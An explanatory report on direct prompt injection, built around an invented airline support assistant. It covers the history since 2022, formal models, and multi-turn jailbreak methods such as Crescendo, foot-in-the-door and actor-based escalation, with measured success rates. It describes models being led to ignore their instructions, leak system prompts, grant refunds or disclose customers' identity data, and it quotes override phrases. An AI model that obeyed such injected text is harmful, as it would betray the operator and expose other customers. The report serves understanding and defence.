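# Direct prompt injection: how conversation can lead language-model applications to harmful actions or the disclosure of identity data

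## What is a language-model application, and what counts as prompt injection?

Direct prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. Someone chatting with the software writes messages that lead the model to break the rules of the company running it, for example by paying out money it should keep or revealing another person's address. A language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to continue a passage. The attack takes no programming because the model's instructions are written in ordinary language, just as users' messages are. Researchers have known of the weakness since 2022. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for software developers, ranks prompt injection first among the risks to such software in its 2026 list, as it did in the two earlier editions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest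 LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten if the ranking had used only recorded incidents. OWASP attributes the low number of incidents to security teams' hard work against the attack, which may be right, but the number alone is not enough to confirm it.

### The parts of an application

A language-model application is a product that combines a language model with instructions, data and often tools. An invented airline support assistant will serve as the example from here on. Customers write to it about their flights in a chat window on the airline's website. The airline is the operator, meaning that it builds and runs the application, though it probably pays a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic for access to the model.

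The airline's engineers start with a system prompt, standing instructions that the application places before every conversation. In it, they instruct the model to discuss only the airline's flights, to ask for a booking reference and a birth date before discussing a booking, and to grant refunds only for flights that the airline cancelled. The customer's messages come next. When a customer mentions a booking, the application fetches the record from the airline's database and adds it to the model's input. Some applications also keep a memory, notes from earlier conversations that the software copies into later ones. The assistant also has tools to look up a booking, change the contact address on it, and issue a refund of up to 200 euros.

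The context is all the text the model reads before it writes its next reply. In *SoK*, a survey of how attackers construct prompt injections, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) write it as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message, and d is everything the software has brought in from elsewhere, such as retrieved documents, tool results and memory. The model should follow s and u and treat d purely as information. Vendors rank the parts more finely in their documents. As Damianakis and Psounis summarize them, the developer's safety rules come first, followed by the operator's prompt and then the user's message, while retrieved text has no authority. Vendors do not share a standard ranking. They disagree, for instance, about how much authority the model's earlier replies have, and those replies make up a good part of the context in a long conversation.

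The software has to preserve this ranking when it joins the separate parts into one text, because a model takes in a single sequence of tokens, which are words and fragments of words. It joins them using a chat template, a fixed pattern that puts a marker before each part to show whether it belongs to the system, the user or the assistant. Many recent models have another marker for the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. By a customer's third message, the sequence contains the system prompt, the first two messages, each followed by its reply, and the new message. It ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. At the next turn (a turn is one user message and its reply), the software assembles the whole sequence again with the latest exchange added. The airline's rule about refunds and a stranger's remark about refunds are now parts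 of the same sequence. Respan (2026), a vendor of testing tools that summarises the new OWASP list, describes them as tokens on one stream "with no enforced trust boundary between them".

Role markers influence models less than their designers intended, according to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. In ordinary training conversations, text marked as the user's also looks like a user's text, so nobody can tell whether the model relies on the marker or the style. The researchers therefore took neutral passages of web text and wrapped each one in five different role markers. They used these to build a probe that measures, from the model's internal state, which role it assigns to a piece of text. When the marker and the style conflicted, the assigned role matched the style, so text that a user had typed in the style of the model's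 own reasoning registered as the model's own reasoning. Rewording such messages to remove that style but keep their meaning cut the attacks' average success rate from 61% to 10%, according to figures that the software developer Simon Willison relayed in June 2026.

### From a reply to an action

A model produces only text, so a persuaded model needs a tool call to move money. The airline's engineers describe each tool's name, purpose and required details in the context. When the conversation seems to warrant a refund, the model writes a structured request that names the refund tool and fills in a booking reference and an amount. Ordinary software extracts the request from the model's output and passes it to the airline's payment system, which pays the refund. The software then adds the result to the context as more text, and the model generates a reply telling the customer that 120 euros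 are on the way.

The payment system receives a well-formed request from the airline's own assistant, sent with the assistant's credentials, but takes no part in the conversation. In the simplest version of the application, assumed for now, the payment system carries out any such request under the limit. The rules about birth dates and cancelled flights exist only as sentences in the system prompt.

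This makes the assistant a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that has more rights than the person asking it for help and can end up using those rights for that person's ends. The assistant can open any booking in the database because it has to serve every passenger, while passengers cannot open the database themselves. The airline's website can also open any booking, but its fixed code uses a login to decide whose booking to show. In the assistant, a model makes that decision by weighing one piece of text against another. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, traces the problem to the model's use of learned heuristics, without hard constraints, to resolve conflicting instructions. OWASP's *LLM01*, the entry on prompt injection in the first edition of the list, describes a support chatbot that fails in this way. A user's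 message tells it to forget its instructions, and it then queries private data and sends e-mails through a poorly protected backend function.

The most obvious thing an impostor would want from the airline's assistant is a refund to their own card, kept under 200 euros and perhaps repeated. The impostor could also use the booking record. It holds a name, birth date, phone number and home address, which are all identity data (information that identifies a person or gives access to their accounts), along with the dates when the house will be empty. The contact address may be the best target. If the impostor changes it to their own, they receive the airline's messages, including the codes that let a customer back into a locked account, and the real customer stops hearing from the airline. Before trying for any of these, the impostor might try to obtain the system prompt, which lists the questions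 that the assistant has to ask. OWASP's first-edition entry includes this case too, and notes that a stolen prompt helps an attacker construct subtler attacks.

Some attackers are genuine customers who want more than the rules allow. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) tested what such customers could get, using a hundred attack scripts across ten kinds of customer service and five widely used models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Two language models graded every reply from 0 to 5, and a grade of 4 or more counted as a success. Airline support had the highest attack success rate (the share of attempts counted as successful), at about 56%, compared with 28% for a hotel front desk and between 2% and 6% for a healthcare portal, a housing chatbot and a second-hand marketplace. After adjustment for the kind of service and the grader, success rates across models ranged from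 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 26.5% for DeepSeek v3.2. The figures for individual services are rough because each rests on only about ten scripts. Zhang also scored only the first reply and switched the tools off, so the models could not issue refunds or take other actions. The success rates therefore measure how often a model agreed in words to something it should have declined.

### Where authors draw the line

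In direct prompt injection, the attacker's text is in the user's message. In indirect prompt injection, it is in material that the model reads for someone else, such as a web page or an e-mail. For example, if a traveller hides an instruction in a letter of complaint and an airline employee later asks a model to summarise the letter, the attack is indirect, and the employee has done nothing wrong. A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to break the safety rules its developer trained into it, such as the rule against explaining how to make a weapon. It does not require a system prompt or a business that has deployed the model in an application.

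In practice, sources define these terms differently. OWASP's first-edition entry gave "jailbreaking" as another name for direct prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* made jailbreaking one form of prompt injection, and the 2026 edition, according to Respan, makes it a subset of direct injection, distinguished by the attacker's aim of getting past the safety rules. Willison (2024), who popularised the term "prompt injection", had already objected to merging the two in a post titled *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. By his definition, reproduced in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection occurs only when an application joins a developer's trusted prompt to a stranger's untrusted input. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) counts role hijacking as direct injection but excludes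 all other jailbreaks.

The terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" cause confusion partly because people distinguish them by different criteria. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) and *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* both distinguish them by the attacker's goal. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal and target, but an injection by its method, which is to override an instruction that the application or its user had given. By their definitions, the categories overlap, but neither contains the other. Getting a support bot to recommend a competitor is an injection but not a jailbreak, because developers don't train models to refuse that. A trick that extracts forbidden content from a model with no system prompt is only a jailbreak.

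Whether an attack is labelled prompt injection or jailbreaking affects who can fix the problem and which test results apply. According to OWASP's 2025 entry, an operator can act against injection through the system prompt and input handling, whereas preventing jailbreaks depends on continual updates to the model's training. A model that reliably refuses to discuss explosives may still grant refunds that the airline's rules forbid, because a refund is harmless in itself. Collections of test attacks often mix the two kinds. Damianakis and Psounis took 24 attack templates from one safety benchmark for AI agents and classified 20 of them as jailbreaks. Jailbreak experiments are still relevant to the airline's problem because the same constructions, such as an assigned persona or a ban on refusing, appear in both kinds of attack, but the success rates measured for jailbreaks do not apply to injection.

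From here on, direct prompt injection means an attack in which the user's own messages make the model violate the operator's instructions. The victim is the operator, who loses the refund, or another customer, whose address is disclosed or whose account is taken over. OWASP's 2025 wording also covers users who alter a model's behavior by accident, but this usage excludes them. It also excludes an impostor who has obtained a customer's booking reference and birth date and types them in when asked. That person has defeated the airline's authentication, its way of checking who someone is, but the model has followed its instructions. Attached files are harder to classify. If the impostor attaches a document with instructions in it, OWASP's 2026 definition, as Respan reports it, makes the attack direct, because the user supplied the text. Damianakis and Psounis group uploaded files with web pages,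 among the material that should carry no authority. The conversations that matter here consist of typed messages, so the classification of files makes little difference.

Direct injection deserves attention because even one conversation can do a lot of harm if the application has broad permissions. The airline's assistant, for example, can open every booking. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* recounts that the researchers who introduced indirect injection concluded it was the more dangerous kind, since a single poisoned document can reach any number of users, whereas a direct attacker works through one conversation at a time.

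### What the attacker has

Damianakis and Psounis assume a "black-box" adversary, who sees only the system's inputs and outputs. In direct prompt injection, this adversary is an ordinary end-user who knows roughly what kind of system prompt to expect but not its wording, and who may write the messages by hand or generate them with a machine. The impostor in the airline example is such an adversary, with a chat window, time, the model's replies, and perhaps a little knowledge of the customer, such as a name. The impostor has no access to the application's code, the model's internals or the airline's database, and no accomplice on the staff.

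The impostor can still learn from each reply. If a refusal includes an explanation, the impostor learns which rule blocked the request. Models also choose their words partly at random, so a message that fails once may work later. For this reason, Damianakis and Psounis define the attacker's aim as finding the text x that maximises the probability Pr[JUDGE(R, O) = True], where R is the model's response, O is what the attacker wants, and JUDGE is a yes-or-no test of whether the response delivers it in breach of the rules. Suppose the impostor's best message works one time in twenty. If the attempts are independent and the airline does not stop them, the chance of at least one success in twenty tries is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

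## How does prompt engineering control a model, and why does it leave room for injection?

Prompt engineering means wording and arranging text so that a model does what the operator wants, as the airline's engineers did when they wrote the system prompt. It works because training has made models responsive to whatever is in their context. The impostor at the airline's chat window relies on the same responsiveness and does much the same thing as the engineers, searching for text that makes a particular reply more probable.

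### From continuing text to following instructions

A language model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. By itself, this process just continues a document. Until about 2020, a company that wanted a model to do a specific task, such as sorting complaints, usually had to fine-tune it, which means adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside the model that are set during training) using thousands of examples of the task.

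Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, showed that a few lines of text could often replace further training. They trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, then kept those parameters fixed, so everything specific to a task had to come from the input. A zero-shot prompt only described the task. A one-shot prompt added one worked example, and a few-shot prompt added as many as would fit, typically between 10 and 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no example, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last score was the best at the time for a model answering without looking anything up.

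This is called in-context learning. Suppose a prompt contains five complaints, each followed by the word "refund" or "reject", and then a sixth with no label. The most probable continuation is one of those two words, and the five examples shift the odds between them. Brown and colleagues think models acquire this ability during training because ordinary documents sometimes contain the same small task several times in a row. They left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training. Either way, the examples affect the output because they are in the context, regardless of who put them there.

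GPT-3 was still hard to instruct because it was trained to predict web text, and a web page that opens with a question may well continue with another question. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, attributed the problem to the difference between predicting the next token of a web page and doing what a user asks. They addressed it with a form of instruction tuning, which is further training on requests and good responses to them. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on some 13,000 prompts with such answers. The contractors then ranked alternative answers to other prompts, and the researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, the researchers adjusted the fine-tuned GPT-3 so that its answers scored well with the second model.

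Contractors preferred answers from the resulting model, InstructGPT, to answers from GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and to answers from GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt in 71%. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3. InstructGPT also followed explicit constraints more reliably, and a system prompt like the airline's is largely a list of constraints.

The same paper reports that in most cases the models followed the user's instruction even where that could do harm. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 of the same size. In this training, "the user" meant whoever had written the prompt. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out the model on OpenAI's experimental web page, and the contractors who ranked the answers could not see the setting in which an answer would appear. Their rankings rewarded doing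 what the prompt asked, not weighing one author's authority against another's. Developers have since added training that ranks instructions by their source, and a later section covers the results.

### The same techniques in an attacker's hands

The simplest technique is to give the model an instruction. The airline's prompt tells the model to grant refunds only for flights that the airline cancelled, and a careful engineer adds what to do in doubtful cases, such as a flight that left nine hours late. Users can write instructions too, and one of the earliest attacks told the model to disregard its previous instructions. Newer versions look more official. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a public contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models by planting text in material such as e-mails, code files and web pages.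 One group of similar entries were written to look like formal documents that replaced the standard guidelines, and they worked on five models in eight scenarios. The contest tested indirect injection, so its success rates do not apply to the airline's chat window, but a user can type the same kind of text there.

Engineers also assign the model a role. A system prompt often opens by telling the model that it is, say, a courteous support agent for an airline. That one sentence sets the tone, the subject and what counts as a sensible answer, presumably because the training text contains so much writing by people in recognisable jobs. An attacker can give the model a different role, or claim one themselves, such as supervisor or tester. *AprielGuard* (2025), a paper on a safety filter, lists role-play among its attacks, along with messages that imitate the system's or the assistant's turn.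 In the contest, the family of attacks with the widest reach described the whole exchange as a simulation with its own control panel. Its 63 nearly identical texts worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

Examples can convey a rule that is hard to put into words. The airline might include two sample exchanges, one of which shows the assistant politely declining a refund and offering a voucher. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes few-shot prompting as supplying a pattern that maps inputs to outputs. An attacker can supply a different pattern, in which the assistant has already complied. *Goal Hijacking Attack on Large Language Models via Pseudo-Conversation Injection* (2024) tested fabricated exchanges placed after a genuine prompt, so that the original request looked finished and the attacker's looked like the next one. This method beat earlier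 ones on versions of ChatGPT and the Chinese model Qwen. Exchanges written for the particular task worked best, and a variant without any of the chat template's markers was the hardest for keyword filters to catch.

For longer tasks, engineers have the model work in steps: find the booking, compare the birth date, check whether the airline cancelled the flight, and then decide. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), another textbook, explains the related technique of chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples include the reasoning that leads to each answer. Sometimes a short request to reason step by step is enough. The steps help because the model computes each new one from text that includes the earlier ones.

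An attacker can therefore write the reasoning steps for the model, ending with the conclusion that every check has been passed. Forged reasoning had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified, at 4.3% of nearly 14,000 submissions. Telling the model to switch off its doubts was close behind at 4.1%, and the organisers had turned off the models' own reasoning in most cases. Still, the result fits the role confusion that Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell measured. Attackers can also break a forbidden request into steps and spread them over several turns, which is the subject of the next section.

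### How the flaw came to light in 2022

The first known report of prompt injection was made privately. Preamble, a company that sells AI safety tools, told OpenAI about the weakness on 3 May 2022, according to its paper *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). OpenAI confirmed receipt the same day. Preamble sent further examples on 4 May and suggestions for reducing the risk on 19 May, and published its account on 22 September.

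The flaw was public by then, because the data scientist Riley Goodside had posted a demonstration on Twitter around 11 September (The Decoder, a news site, gives the date as the 12th). Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a passage into French, but the passage contained an instruction to ignore that request and output a taunt. GPT-3 output the taunt, and did so again after Goodside added a warning that the passage might contain tricks and that the model must not listen to them. Willison's *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), posted on 12 September, named the attack and explained that it mattered because companies were already building products by joining their own instructions to text from strangers.

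Goodside next proposed presenting the passage as a quoted string in a fixed data format. This looked promising until Brian Mastenbrook bypassed it with a passage containing a finished translation in the same format, followed by a new instruction. On 15 September a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Users soon made it print nonsense, disclose its instructions (to respond positively to remote work) and threaten the president. Nobody lost money, but direct injection had worked on a live product within days of the attack being named.

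*Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) followed the anecdotes with measurements of how often injection succeeds. Perez and Ribeiro inserted hostile user input into each of 35 prompts from OpenAI's page of sample applications. The inputs attempted either goal hijacking, which aims to make the application drop its task and print a phrase the attacker chose, or prompt leaking, which aims to make it reveal its own instructions. On text-davinci-002, the newest model tested, the best hijacking attack with a hostile phrase worked 58.6% of the time and the best leaking attack 23.6%.

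Small changes in the form of an attack had a large effect on these rates. Hijacking succeeded in 43.6% of attempts with no separator between the application's text and the attack, and in 58.6% with a row of ten characters between them. It succeeded 70.0% of the time when the target phrase was harmless, compared with 49.3% when the phrase was a call to violence. This matters to the airline because a refund confirmation is also a harmless phrase. For leaking, an order to print the instructions worked in only 2.9% of attempts. Disguising the order as a spelling check raised the rate to 12.1%, and adding one more word raised it to 23.6%. Perez and Ribeiro conclude that attackers need little skill, because the model chooses its words partly at random and a failed attack may work when repeated. They counted only printed text, and GPT-3's users could not yet rely on the role markers that chat models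 have.

### A formal account

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, set out what these attacks have in common. An application has a target task, consisting of an instruction sᵗ and data xᵗ. Their example is a program that screens job applicants: sᵗ asks whether the applicant has three years' experience with a certain tool, and xᵗ is the text of the résumé. The application joins the two and sends them to the model f, which returns f(sᵗ ⊕ xᵗ), where ⊕ means placing one text after another. The attacker has a task too, the injected task, with its own instruction sᵉ and data xᵉ. An attack A is any method of building compromised data

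x̃ = A(xᵗ, sᵉ, xᵉ)

so that f(sᵗ ⊕ x̃) answers the injected task. The operator's instruction is still there, word for word. It now has a competitor further down the same text.

Five known attacks differ only in what they place between the genuine data and the second instruction. Liu and colleagues tried them on seven ordinary language tasks, such as spam detection and summarising, using each task as both the target and the injected task. They scored the attacks by the model's average performance on the injected task, from 0 to 1.

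| Attack | What comes before the second instruction | Average score on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Nothing | 0.62 |
| Escape characters | A line break or similar character | 0.66 |
| Context ignoring | A sentence dismissing the earlier instruction | 0.65 |
| Fake completion | A made-up answer to the target task | 0.70 |
| Combined | All of the above additions | 0.75 |

When the researchers gave GPT-4 the injected tasks directly, without an attack, it scored an average of about 0.76. The combined attack was therefore nearly as effective as a direct request. It worked even though role markers separated the instruction, in the system message, from the data, in the user message.

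Further prompt engineering by the operator gave uneven protection. Adding worked examples of the target task made little difference. A warning in the instruction that malicious users might try to change it, much like Goodside's, roughly halved the combined attack's average score, to 0.38. With the warning, the score fell to 0.13 when the application was detecting hate speech but stayed at 0.73 when it was summarising.

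The job applicant in this account never talks to the model, and the victim is the hiring manager who uses the application. Liu and colleagues distinguish this from the case where a malicious user attacks the application itself, and note that such a user can query it repeatedly while composing the attack. Their notation can also describe the airline's assistant, with the system prompt s in place of sᵗ and the customer's message u in place of the data, but the meaning of the second term changes. A résumé shouldn't contain instructions for the model, so a designer can at least aim for a model that ignores any that appear there. A customer's message is supposed to contain requests, so a support assistant that ignored every instruction in u would be secure but unable to help customers.

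The airline's model has to tell permitted requests from forbidden ones, but their wording may be the same. "Please change my contact address" is a routine request from the passenger but an attack from the impostor. The difference is whether the person has supplied the right booking reference and birth date, which the model has to judge from a conversation that is half written by the impostor in an attack.

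### Is it like SQL injection?

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases that takes its name from SQL, a language for giving them commands. A carelessly built website looks up a customer by pasting whatever the visitor types between two quotation marks in an SQL command. If the visitor types a closing quotation mark and then a command of their own, the database runs that command as well. The usual fix is a parameterised query, in which the website sends the command with an empty slot and passes the visitor's text separately. The database then treats that text as a value, even if it reads like a command.

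In his first post, Willison hoped language models could have something similar, with one field for instructions and another for data. A reader, Niel Thiart, pointed out that one GPT-3 model already had separate fields and that injection through the data field still worked. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison admitted that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable way to beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he had added a note to the first post saying that separate fields looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on current models.

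Database programmers have an older remedy, escaping, which rewrites special characters so that they lose their special meaning. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) tested it on prompts assembled with Handlebars, a tool that fills slots in a template. Escaping lowered the success rate of hijacking attempts from 97% to 91% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 96% to 94% on GPT-4.1 mini and from 68% to 54% on GPT-4o mini. Escaping works for databases because they use quotation marks to tell where a value ends, but a model can follow an instruction that contains no special characters.

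In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, the centre's technical director for platforms research, who signs as David C, argues against comparing the two attacks. A database engine handles commands and values differently, so a fix can enforce the difference, whereas inside a language model there is "only ever 'next token'". Marking the data, training the model to favour instructions and scanning for attacks are all attempts to impose a distinction that the technology lacks. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is. He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a variant of the confused deputy described earlier, and says designers should restrict its possible actions by means outside the model.

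The argument does not quite prove that the problem is permanent. A model that predicts tokens could in principle give the wrong ones a tiny probability, and David C's wording is cautious ("very possible"). But a low probability gives much weaker assurance than a parameterised query, because an attacker can keep trying.

For direct injection, the comparison also fails in a way that David C's example of a candidate's CV does not show. A parameterised query protects a database because a visitor's text should never act as a command, whereas the airline wants the customer's text to act as a command, within limits. Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would still have to decide which of the customer's instructions to carry out.

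David C draws a warning from the history of SQL injection, whether or not prompt injection resembles it technically. SQL injection was known in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when websites everywhere depended on databases and few had protected them. Companies are now adding language models to their products at a similar stage of understanding.

### Are better instruction-followers easier to inject?

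If following instructions in text makes a model both useful and vulnerable, models that do this better should be easier to attack. *Silent Egress* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a model that follows instructions perfectly would carry out an injected instruction exactly as written.

Early results suggest that more capable models are more susceptible to prompt injection. In Perez and Ribeiro's tests, goal hijacking succeeded 13.8% of the time on the smallest GPT-3 model and 58.6% on text-davinci-002. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025), which reports experiments from 2022, found rates of 7.85% for the older GPT-2 and 24.28% for GPT-3. Part of the explanation is that a model has to understand an instruction before it can be misled by one. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) tested models of different sizes on a task in which they had to repeat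 or capitalise sentences without obeying them. Small models could not do the task. Mid-sized models could, but beyond a certain amount of training computation, performance worsened as models began to follow the instructions inside the sentences. The study measured performance by loss, which penalises a model for giving the right answer a low probability, so some of the decline may reflect greater confidence in wrong answers that the models already preferred.

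Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between model size and the combined attack's score across ten models. Larger models are also better at the injected tasks, which alone would raise the score. A second measure reduces that problem by comparing each model's answer under attack with its answer when given the same task directly, and its correlation with model size was 0.64. With only ten models, both correlations are right at the usual threshold of statistical significance. The researchers only suspect that stronger instruction-following is the cause.

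Some later comparisons agree with them. The strongest of three undefended Llama models in *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) had the highest attack success rate on every benchmark. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that models which did their assigned task better also followed injected instructions more often, though it compared GPT-3.5 Turbo with models fine-tuned for a single task, which have little general tendency to follow instructions that an attacker could exploit. When attackers hid instructions in the descriptions of an agent's tools, the five most capable models in *When the Manual Lies* (2026) complied in over 89% of cases, while attacks on a weaker model sometimes failed because it could not carry out the required steps. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* suggests that limited ability may also explain why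 Gemma3-4B, a small model, resisted attacks better than Qwen3-4B, since it was also worse at its ordinary tasks.

Wider and more recent comparisons do not show this pattern. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran more than 26,000 indirect attacks on 19 undefended models and found that attacks tended to succeed slightly less often against models with higher scores on a general knowledge test (a correlation of −0.28). Attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs against GPT-5, but less often against both a newer model from the same developer, GPT-5.4 (12.6%), and a smaller one, GPT-5-Nano (8.4%). GPT-5 often carried out the planted instruction as if it were a first step in the user's task, then finished that task. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, the correlation between attack success and scores on a science test was −0.31 and not significant. Anthropic's largest model was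 the most robust of its three, with attacks succeeding 0.5% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the smallest. Dziemian and colleagues attribute most of the variation to the developer's training methods.

Injection success rates vary widely between different developers' models. In the escaping experiment, GPT-4.1 mini was hijacked in 96% of trials and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 0%. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), instructions hidden in documents worked on Claude Sonnet 5 in 10.7% of trials and on three small open models in 84% to 90%. A low average can hide a weakness to a particular kind of attack. Attacks aimed at falsifying the output worked on Claude Sonnet 5 in 45% of trials.

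Much of the disagreement arises because "following instructions" can mean either the ability to carry out whatever instruction appears in the text or the ability to work out which instruction ought to count. *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection* (2023) found models that had little of the second ability and obeyed any instruction-like phrase, usually one near the end of the prompt. *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example of the second ability. Larger models tended to be worse at translating text that contained an injection, but two instruction-tuned GPT-3.5 models reversed the trend, and a single sample translation in the prompt was enough to avoid it with Llama 2. In *Meta-SecAlign*, training against injection made attacks succeed less often on all three Llama models, including the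 most capable.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns text planted in documents, tools or web pages, where the model should ignore the instruction. Zhang's tests of customer-service models are closer to the airline's case. Success rates in those tests also differed widely among capable models, but five models are too few to separate the effects of capability and training.

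## How does an attacker build up a manipulative conversation?

An attacker using a chat window can spread a request over several messages. They can begin with a question that any assistant would answer, then choose each new message based on the last reply. In most of the experiments below, another language model writes the attacker's messages.

### The loop

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for testing such attacks under equal conditions, describe the exchange with a few symbols. At turn t the attacker sends a message qₜ, and the model M returns the reply

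rₜ = M(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁)

where Hₜ₋₁ is the history, meaning all the earlier messages and replies. The new pair then joins the history, so Hₜ = Hₜ₋₁ ∪ {(qₜ, rₜ)}. The airline's system prompt s stays the same throughout, while H grows. By the sixth turn, H contains five messages from the impostor and five replies from the airline's own assistant.

After reading rₜ, the attacker can go on to the next step, retry the current one in different words, return to an earlier point or give up. To choose, they must estimate how close the reply came to the goal. In automated attacks, another model makes this estimate, and the impostor judges by reading the reply. Some attackers plan every message in advance and depart from the plan only when something goes wrong, while others write each message after seeing the last reply.

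Each pattern below gets the model to accept a premise, meaning only that one of its replies states or relies on it. That reply stays in H, so it is part of the model's input at every later turn. Researchers tested nearly all of these methods as jailbreaks, on requests such as weapon instructions, so the success rates do not apply to the airline.

### Small steps toward the goal

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced Crescendo, a method of gradual escalation. The attacker opens with a general question about the topic. Each later message asks for slightly more and refers to something in the model's last reply, so the attacker rarely has to name the forbidden thing. At each step, the model only has to treat the new request as a continuation of a legitimate task.

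The researchers analyzed one short example on Llama 2 70B, an open model whose output probabilities they could read. The first message asked for a short history of English profanity, the second for a short history of one swear word, and the third for a paragraph using "it". They estimated compliance from the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure" rather than "I", as in "I cannot".

| Messages sent | Estimated compliance with the last one |
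|---|---|
| Second only | 36.2% |
| First and second | 99.99% |
| Second and third | 17.3% |
| All three | 99.9% |
| All three, with the third naming the word | Under 1% |

The last two rows are the most informative because they contain the same request. It succeeded when the attacker pointed to the model's own text and failed when the attacker spelled the request out. This is a single example on an old model, and only the opening word represents the whole reply, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't show how often it works.

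Russinovich and colleagues automated the attack. GPT-4 wrote each message using the goal, its earlier questions, summaries of the replies and a score for each. It had up to ten turns per conversation and ten separate conversations for each of 50 forbidden tasks. Against GPT-4 as the target, an average of 56.2% of conversations succeeded, but 98% of the tasks succeeded in at least one conversation. For Gemini Pro, the figures were 82.6% and 100%. The second figure is higher for each model because the attacker could start again in a new conversation.

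Psychologists have found a related pattern in people, the foot-in-the-door effect, in which agreeing to a small request makes someone more likely to agree to a larger one. In a 1966 experiment, people who had displayed a small safe-driving sign were much more willing to put up a large, ugly one later. *Foot In The Door* (2024) applies the idea to language models and stresses that the first request should be harmless, relevant and hard to refuse.

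*Foot-In-The-Door* (Weng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automates this. A helper model writes 12 versions of the forbidden request, ranging from benign to fully explicit, and the attack sends them in order. If the target refuses one, the program deletes the refused message from the history and checks the target's last answer. If that answer was more cautious than its question called for, the program points out the mismatch and prompts the target to revise it. Otherwise, it inserts a request halfway between the last accepted one and the refused one. The attack depends on the target treating each answer as the standard for the next.

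With three attempts per request, the attack succeeded on an average of 94% of the requests in one test set and 91% in another, across seven models from GPT-4o to small open ones. It needed about 16 messages per request. Without the bridging and the revisions, success fell from 98% to 59% on Llama 3 8B but only from 92% to 75% on Llama 3.1 8B, so the rising sequence alone accounted for much of the success. When Weng and colleagues shortened the sequence, keeping only the later steps still worked well, but jumping from a few early steps to the final request worked much less well. The friendly opening apparently matters less than avoiding a large jump near the end.

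### Going around the subject

*LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes ActorBreaker, an attack that pursues its goal through questions about a person, book, event or organisation connected with it. The paper's example starts with Ted Kaczynski, an American terrorist who made bombs, and moves gradually from the man to the bombs. The attack depends on the model treating the questions as history or biography, and most of them could come from a student.

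To find such starting points, an attacking model lists "actors" that created, carried out, spread, received, assisted or regulated the harmful activity. It then plans a chain of topics from one actor to the goal and drafts the whole conversation by itself, predicting the target's answers. This saves effort because models trained on similar text tend to give similar answers. During the real conversation, the attacker drops a chain if the target lacks information on the subject.

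Ren and colleagues allowed three actors per goal and at most five questions per actor. Across six models, the attack succeeded 77.7% of the time on average, with rates from 60.0% for an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 to 85.5% for Llama 3 70B. In a separate comparison of the six types of actor on four models, actors who spread the harmful material worked best on three models, and regulators worked worst on three. Regulators may work worse because questions about them lead toward rules and enforcement, though the comparison did not test this.

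An attacker can also split a request into pieces that are harmless separately, which works only if the model treats each piece as unrelated to the others. *SoK: Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 attack methods, including several that do this. In one, the attacker gives a professional reason for each piece. In another, the attacker divides a forbidden program into functions, requests them in separate conversations and then joins the code.

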